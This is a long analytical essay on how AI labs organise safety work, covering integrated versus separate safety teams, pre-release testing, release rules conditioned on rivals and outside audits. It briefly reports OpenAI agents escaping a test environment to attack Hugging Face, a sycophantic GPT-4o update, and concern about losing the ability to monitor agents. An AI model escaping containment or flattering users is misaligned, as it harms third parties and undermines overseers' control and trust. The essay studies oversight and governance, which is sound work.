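Safety sometimes requires a delay or an expense that the people launching a model would rather avoid. The argument for a separate safety team assumes that staff are more reluctant to ask for a delay when their bonuses and promotions depend on the launch. A team with its own budget, and a manager who has no release date to meet, should ask more freely. The argument also assumes that someone with the power to stop the launch will listen. Google's reviewers were independent enough to conclude in 2023 that Bard was not ready, but they couldn't stop the launch.

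One argument for putting safety staff inside research and product teams is that faults are easiest to fix while a model is still in training. Finding them at that stage requires access to unfinished models and to information that engineers mention informally but never write down. A team outside the training group gets both late or not at all. Developers may also take advice more readily from colleagues than from inspectors who arrive at the end. These benefits depend on managers still leaving safety staff time for safety work when a launch is near.

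Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. Safety staff inside the training group would find 80 but, with a deadline coming, insist on repairing only 60% of those, which would remove 48 faults. A separate team would start later and find only 50, but it would insist on repairing 90%, which would remove 45. If a rival's launch brings the deadline forward, the inside staff still find 80 faults but insist on repairing only half, which removes 40. The separate team still insists on 90% but has time to find only 30, so it removes 27. In this invented example, competition harms both arrangements but harms the separate team more, because a hurried lab first cuts the weeks in which that team works.

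A lab's internal records could show which assumptions are closer to the truth. The case for separation would be stronger if former safety staff from integrated teams described faults they had noticed but not reported, or if staff stopped raising objections after a merger. Evidence for integration would include separate reviewers repeatedly missing faults that developers already knew about, or a merger leading to more repairs during training. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update gives some support to both cases. Integration might have brought the relevant research into the release process, and the expert testers who were uneasy about the update lacked the authority to stop its release.

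### OpenAI's first separate teams

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to a report by The Information, summarised in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed models for serious dangers, and Superalignment studied how people could keep control of AI more capable than themselves.

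OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team that was to receive the 20% of compute, in May 2024. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had just left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups and said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Leike soon joined Anthropic to lead similar work.

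Superalignment had its own leaders and mission, but it relied on the same executives as every other team for chips. The case for separate teams depends on their having an independent budget, and according to Leike, Superalignment never had one. Its short life is therefore weak evidence against separate teams in general.

Integration also depends on people staying long enough to do the work. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024, citing an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

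The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the wider world were ready for human-level AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, he said the company was moving the team's members to other groups. He wanted to publish more freely, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready. OpenAI said it supported his wish to do policy research outside the industry, but that wish does not explain why the team had to close.

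Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She left at the end of 2024, after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News. When she joined, people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization", she said, as quoted by the news site NeuronFeed. She also said Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Keeping a review board separate does not help if a commercial partner can launch without its review.

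A later reorganisation fits the case for integration better. In August 2025, four months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, roughly 14 researchers who shaped how its models interact with people, into the larger post-training group, TechCrunch reported. Models learn to flatter during post-training, so researchers who want to prevent flattery have good reason to work in that group.

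### Safety joins research in 2026

OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other groups. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he said the team's research was "wrapping up". Neither article suggests that the team tested models or could delay their release, so its closure is poor evidence that OpenAI weakened its checks on releases.

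OpenAI made a more important change in July 2026, when it combined safety and research. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving after the reorganisation. His work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mia Glaese, previously the head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety, and the safety teams now reported to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

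In a memo explaining the merger, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quoted the memo, which Wired had obtained. Chen told Wired that safety staff would now have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

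Chen's reasoning is sound if the release schedule is fixed, because when a lab puts out a model every few weeks, a team that waits for the finished model has hardly any time to test it. But the lab sets its own pace, largely in response to fast-moving rivals, and a separate safety chief might have argued for slowing down. Glaese now has to weigh research progress against safety herself, whereas two executives might once have argued about it in front of Chen. Her background in alignment may make her a better judge of that conflict than a product manager would be, but it doesn't make the conflict easier for outsiders to see.

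The reorganisation also came at a bad time, in the same month that OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Wired described the changes to the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models as messy. Even a good new structure can do harm for a few months while people learn who is responsible for what.

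### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and designed ways to contain those risks. Its leadership had been unstable. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Preparedness's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. The company said at the time that it had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", an internal committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

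That August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

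TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first repeated the Financial Times report without asking OpenAI for comment, which TNW later said it should have done. According to its update, nobody disputes that different people are responsible for different risks. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether those people still form a team.

Whether someone still combines the separate assessments matters more than the name. A model might be slightly below the danger line for both cyberattacks and self-improvement, but the two abilities together could make it more dangerous than either assessment suggests. Jain can combine the findings if she has the time and enough staff of her own. Scandinaro now works only on the implications of self-improving AI, which is important but narrower than his old job.

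OpenAI reportedly called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sells shares to the public (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Altman had also told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the main ChatGPT business. The published accounts don't quote him applying that phrase to safety, and it much more obviously fits Sora, the video app that OpenAI closed.

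The best short argument in the company's favour, also from TNW, is that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, which is why many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams. Some evidence suggests that the new arrangement could still stop a model. OpenAI slowed its next model in August because of its cyber capabilities, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unknown who made the August decision, so the credit might belong to integrated safety staff, the board or executives alarmed by the Hugging Face attack.

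Agarwal left in July, and Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August. A person familiar with the company told Axios that the wider series of executive departures was a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The departures make the effect of the new reporting lines harder to judge, because if OpenAI's safety work gets worse, the loss of experienced people could just as easily be the cause.

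### Ethics staff and launch dates

Interviews with people who do this work complicate both arguments. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at companies that develop or use AI. Most said their work was reactive and started only when journalists or regulators applied pressure. Responsibility for it was unclear, and the company's incentives often conflicted with its stated values, so the work depended heavily on individuals who cared enough to take it on.

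The practitioners generally hoped that responsibility for ethics would be part of every stage of product development, with clear duties and matching rewards, rather than belong to a separate oversight team. That requires much more than moving seven people into other groups, because a product team that gains an ethicist but keeps the same targets still has the same incentives.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Their paper, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), reports three obstacles. Ethics had to compete for attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was also hard to measure, and managers rewarded what they could count, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. Finally, frequent reorganisations meant that these workers lost the contacts and knowledge they relied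 on.

As a result, individual ethics workers with no formal power had to persuade product managers to spend time on a problem, often by drawing on personal goodwill, and risked becoming known as people who slow everyone down. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Both groups of researchers interviewed small numbers of people, many of whom worked on fairness rather than catastrophic risks, so the results may not apply to lab staff who test models for weapons risks. But the finding about reorganisation is worrying for OpenAI, whose safety staff have been reorganised nearly every year since 2023.

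The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such risks from outside. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff can't check the evidence, and some may keep quiet.

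### Spaceflight, banks and the three lines

Older industries have also argued over whether safety staff should be separate from the teams they check. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff were funded by the programme they were supposed to check.

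The board recommended an independent technical authority that alone could grant exceptions to technical standards and would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The argument for a separate safety team relies on almost exactly these conditions, including the power to say no, which a team like Superalignment never had.

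Where people work and whom they report to are separate choices, although companies usually announce them together. NASA later allowed many of its technical authorities to work within projects while keeping their funding and reporting lines separate from the project manager's. An AI lab could similarly have a safety researcher work with the training team and see every unfinished model, while someone outside research decided the researcher's pay.

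The comparison has limits. Engineers had written standards for the shuttle, so it was clear when a manager was asking for an exception, while labs still disagree about what a safe model is. NASA also had no rival selling cheaper shuttle flights in 2003, yet the board found that schedule pressure had affected decisions. Labs would therefore still have some deadlines without product competition.

Banks and many other firms use a more elaborate scheme called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023) applies it to AI companies. Research and product teams form the first line and are responsible for the risks of what they build. Risk specialists form the second line, which advises the first and challenges its decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are working and report to the board of directors rather than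 to the managers they audit.

The scheme needs both kinds of safety staff. Without the second and third lines, developers would be the only people checking their own work. Specialists working without a first line would spend their time documenting faults that nobody in the training team had been looking for. Schuett argues that the scheme can expose risks that no one is responsible for and help a board oversee managers. He also acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well it works, and many banks had some version of it before the 2008 financial crisis.

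At OpenAI, the first and second lines have shared a boss since July 2026, because Glaese runs both research and safety. More therefore depends on the board, which needs some information from outside management. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who briefly removed Altman in 2023, said in testimony that Musk's lawyers used in court, "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed." An internal auditor could have given her a second source, though an auditor who didn't understand the models would not have been much help.

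### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also keeps its safety research close to model development. It has separate teams for alignment and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and both are in the same division as the people who train Claude. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, responsible for compliance with its safety framework. This gave him the same double role that Glaese now has at OpenAI. The framework at that time partly compensated by letting staff report breaches to him anonymously and providing a way to take complaints about him to the board.

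A company founded by people worried about safety might need less formal separation, because more of its managers would listen, but its safety staff can still face pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2024 study of sycophancy, resigned from Anthropic, one such company, in February 2026 and wrote that he had constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". His letter was about more than AI, and Tech Brew doesn't report any particular decision he objected to.

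Google now divides the work by task. Alignment research and Gemini's safety training stay inside DeepMind, while the roughly 90 people it moved in September 2026, some of whom test for weapons risks, belong to global affairs. This could become a useful test of the two arguments, because many of the same people will have assessed the same family of models before and after the move. Assessments that arrive later and cover less would support integration, while more critical assessments that lead Google to delay a model would support separation. Outsiders will be able to tell only if Google publishes enough information.

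### Whether the work ends when a team closes

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. In the Musk case, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, testified that other teams were continuing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, and listed teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. He testified before the July reorganisation, and he said only that some of the research continued, so much of it may have stopped. The total also doesn't show how many of those people study dangers that no customer has complained about.

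When a lab closes a safety team, outsiders can estimate whether its work survived by following the researchers. The work has probably survived if most of them are still at the lab two years later and still publish on the same subject, and probably hasn't if they have left or now write about something else. This check is slow and misses unpublished work.

They can also compare OpenAI's system cards from before and after July 2026. A system card describes a new model's risks and the tests done before release, including those by outside experts. They could count the biological and cyber tests, check whether the hardest ones had disappeared, and see how much time the outside testers had. A shorter list would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of neglect, since a new model might need different tests.

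In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether safeguards are adequate "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't commit the company to sending every decision there. A stronger rule would specify which decisions the group must review and who can overrule it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, monitoring and models' alignment. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors come closer to a third line of defence than anything OpenAI had before, although the company chose them and can presumably end the arrangement.

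Assessors with that access could ask for a record of how often safety staff objected to a training run or launch in the past year, and what happened each time. If staff objected 40 times and managers changed the plan in 25 of those cases, the safety staff have influence, however the lab is organised. If they objected only twice, either the models had unusually few problems or staff had stopped objecting, and the assessors would have to talk to them in private to find out which.

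## Safety testing and release rules when rivals ship first

Safety staff who object to a launch are usually asking for more time to test the model or fix it. A lab whose rival has just released something better has a strong reason to refuse. Several labs also have release rules under which a promise may lapse if a competitor ignores the danger.

### What testing before release involves

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists first break the job into steps and write questions about each one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five steps, from the initial idea to releasing the biological agent. Specialists can write many of these questions before the model exists, although a new ability may require new ones.

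Next, testers try to draw out everything the model can do. An ordinary chatbot refuses dangerous questions, so its score would reflect its refusals as well as its knowledge. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, which may mean training a separate copy, and gives it the best supporting software available. It is trying to match what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

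OpenAI then runs automated tests, each with a preset score that signals possible danger. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert reviewers, outside organisations or laboratory studies. Laboratory studies are slow because cells take time to grow, and researchers can't speed that up to meet a launch date.

If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, engineers have to build them and testers have to attack them. If the testers find a fault, engineers do more post-training or improve the filters, and the testers test the model again because fixing one fault can create another. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject.

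When a lab shortens testing to meet a launch date, the later steps lose the largest share of their time. Suppose a lab plans ten weeks of testing: two to draw out the model's abilities, four for expert review, three for repairs and one for retesting. If the lab cuts this to four weeks because a rival launches, and the first step still takes two, only two weeks remain for work that was meant to take eight. Total testing time falls by 60%, but the time for review, repairs and retesting falls by 75%.

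### From months to days

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

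In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

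GPT-4 is a generous baseline for testing time, because it was a big advance on earlier models and OpenAI held it back for months after training. A lab that makes a small improvement to a model it has already tested shouldn't need another six months. The tester's remark is still troubling, because a one-week test would have missed the abilities the tester described.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient, and Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and therefore needed tests that could keep up. OpenAI said it would continue expert reviews as a check on the automated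 tests.

Automation works well when the main difficulty is the number of attempts needed. Suppose a trick for bypassing a model's safeguards works once in 5,000 tries. A team that makes 1,000 attempts has an 18% chance of finding it, while a program that makes 10,000 has an 86% chance and might finish overnight.

Anthropic has reported some progress of this kind. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties for the biological filters that ran from April to September. The company set the goal and judged the result itself. Attacking a filter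 is also unusually easy to automate, because a program can quickly check whether an attempt has worked.

Automated tests help less when nobody knows what to look for, or when the question is what a person could achieve with weeks of the model's help. Even a generous schedule can leave too little time to investigate such cases if it requires too many tests. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after every three months' worth of post-training improvements. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter one had forced staff to favour frequent tests over thorough tests and developing better methods.

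Former OpenAI staff also told the Financial Times that testers had sometimes examined an earlier version of a model than the one customers received. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. They may have been, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update two weeks later came from changes that had also looked harmless.

### Late reports and cautious releases

A hurried launch can lead to rushed safety tests or a late safety report, which are different problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. If so, the delay did not make the model less safe, but it prevented outsiders from checking the tests before the public started using the model, when their criticism could have done the most good.

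Labeling a model "experimental" doesn't reduce the harm someone could do with dangerous instructions from it. If the label exempts a lab from reporting, the lab can use the model to compete for users before it publishes a safety report.

In 2026 some labs released their most capable models more cautiously. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, to only a handful of trusted organisations, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. A limited release lets a lab show rivals and investors what it has built while testing continues, but it suits a specialist security tool better than a chatbot that needs hundreds of millions of users.

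OpenAI's Astra was a harder test of a lab's rules. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the higher of its framework's two danger levels. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

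Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, noted that the company had not yet determined what those safeguards would be and said the framework was not much of a commitment. The rule still made OpenAI write a standard before going ahead with Astra. But OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, so a rival's launch could affect both decisions.

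California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, the lower of its two danger levels. A model reaches this level if, for example, it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

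The framework sets several conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Read literally, the requirement to stay more protective would also force OpenAI to raise its safeguards again if the rival improved.

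Google DeepMind takes a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommends some protections for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless all the relevant labs adopt them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what the others do. For example, Google's expensive security for model weights prevents less harm if thieves can easily steal an equally capable model from another company. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's and doesn't include the same list of conditions.

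A rival's behaviour might release OpenAI from a voluntary promise, but not from a legal duty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks like OpenAI's have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the EU's AI Act covers. The voluntary rules may also change soon. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

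### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. GovAI reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

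| Version | Date | Main change affecting training and release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise but makes the tests and safeguards more flexible |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of insiders whom security must be able to stop |
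| 3.0 | February 2026 | Makes the main promises to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research ability that triggers those promises |

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of the early changes, and some are convincing. A fixed test written in 2023 could easily miss a danger that appears in 2025. The timing of version 2.2 raises more doubt, because it came out eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to require the security standard that the revision had just narrowed. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks in question.

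*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made a much larger change by separating what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still recommends much stronger measures for more capable models, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets that Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

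The firmest promises about delay now stand in an appendix on competitors, and they cover only "highly capable" models, which can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic promises to delay such a model as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
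- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor whose safety measures are weak or unknown. This may well be the most likely situation, and it is the one where pressure to release early is greatest. The second promise is hard to trigger even if most competitors behave well. If each of three competitors independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all three do is only 51%.

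OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat missing information about rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in force until it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without them. Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only if it has evidence about rivals, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic softened this a little in version 3.1, saying it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats this statement. The decision is still up to Anthropic's managers, as it would have been without the statement.

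The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if overall progress runs at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

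Suppose progress would have halved this year without AI's help, but automated research kept it steady. AI would have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic says this wouldn't count, because steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the promises to delay might not apply even when half of the year's progress depends on AI.

In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run.

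### The dispute over conditional rules

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

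This argument is stronger if the careful lab's research also makes other companies' models safer, or if its example leads governments to act, because losing its place at the front could then do real harm. It is weaker if the lab mostly builds another dangerous model, since the world loses little when it stops. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint still reduced the chance of catastrophe, mainly because that lab did less research. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

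A conditional rule may also discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards to win customers, because the rival has less to gain if it expects OpenAI to loosen its own in response. The threat works only if the rival believes it, and carrying it out leaves two companies with weaker safeguards instead of one.

Critics can point out that every lab is another lab's rival. Suppose three labs each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one then releases a model that blocks only 60%. The second lab cites the first and drops to 70%. The third cites both and drops to 65%. A condition like OpenAI's keeps the other two above 60%, but the least careful company still determines that minimum. Without such a condition, the others could drop to 60% or lower.

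The test of whether a change "meaningfully" increases the overall risk has a similar weakness. Five labs might each correctly conclude that loosening their own safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by only 0.2 percentage points, but if all five did it, the chance would rise by one percentage point. A lab's managers would also make this judgement while a competitor was taking their customers, when they would be most tempted to underestimate the risk.

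### Two labs and one rule

Suppose two labs each require three months of testing for a dangerous model. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for one lab, based on its profits and the risk of a disaster. The other lab faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the rule | 10 | 2 |
| Lab drops the rule | 7 | 4 |

If the rival keeps the rule, the lab does better by keeping it too, with a payoff of 10 rather than 7. Releasing early might win customers, but it would also create a risk the lab would rather avoid. If the rival drops the rule, the lab faces that risk anyway and would also lose customers by keeping the rule, so it does better by dropping it, with a payoff of 4 rather than 2. Economists call this an assurance game because each side wants to cooperate as long as it can be sure the other will too.

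The lab's decision therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep the rule. If it puts the chance at 30%, keeping the rule is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 on average and dropping it is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9, so the lab drops it. It would keep the rule only if it put the chance above 40%. Two labs can therefore both drop the rule because neither trusts the other enough, even though each would prefer that both keep it.

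If an inspector has an 80% chance of noticing a broken rule early enough for the other lab to drop it too, a lab that cheats will usually get 4 instead of 7. A lab that keeps the rule while its rival cheats will usually get 4 instead of 2.

| With an inspector | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps the rule | 10 | 3.6 |
| Lab drops the rule | 4.6 | 4 |

If the lab still sees a 30% chance that its rival will keep the rule, keeping the rule is now worth about 5.5 and dropping it about 4.2. Keeping it is the better choice even if the lab puts that chance at only 7%. The inspector has greatly reduced what a lab loses by wrongly trusting its rival, but hasn't made either lab more honest.

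Inspection can help even when a lab would rather cheat. Suppose being the only lab to drop the rule were worth 12 instead of 7. Without an inspector, a lab would drop the rule however much it trusted its rival. With one, cheating on an honest rival would bring only 5.6 on average, less than the 10 from keeping the rule. False alarms would undo some of this benefit, because a lab that wrongly believed its rival had cheated would also drop the rule.

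### Who could check

Labs can test some of a rival's safeguards by opening an account and trying to get around them. But only someone inside the rival company can check how long it spent on expert review, which faults it found, or what its unreleased models can do.

The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 can do some of this. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. ITPro does not describe any of the four as checking whether OpenAI gave its testers enough time or followed its release rules.

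Their access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised outsiders in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before having a substantial conversation, which could deter employees from reporting a rushed test. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

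Checks at a single company would not give its rivals much assurance about each other. The White House accord could cover more of the industry. On 3 December the administration said the six signatories had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027. However, each company apparently hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

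A government inspector would not have that problem but might be open to political influence. The American government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. In November, sources told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Companies are less likely to trust an inspector's word and hold back if they suspect that politics affects which labs pass.

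### Outside grades

The best-known outside grading of AI companies' safety is the AI Safety Index, published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They based the grades on public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

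Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F, according to Min (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. No company got an A in any category. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the graders found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments. The institute also worried that these changes would press other companies to lower their standards, and critics fear that conditional rules will do the same.

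The low grades partly reflect how much companies were willing to disclose. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba didn't answer the survey. A company that doesn't answer may have little safety work to describe, or it may have done work that the graders can't see and so can't credit. Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. The institute also isn't neutral, and in November it condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

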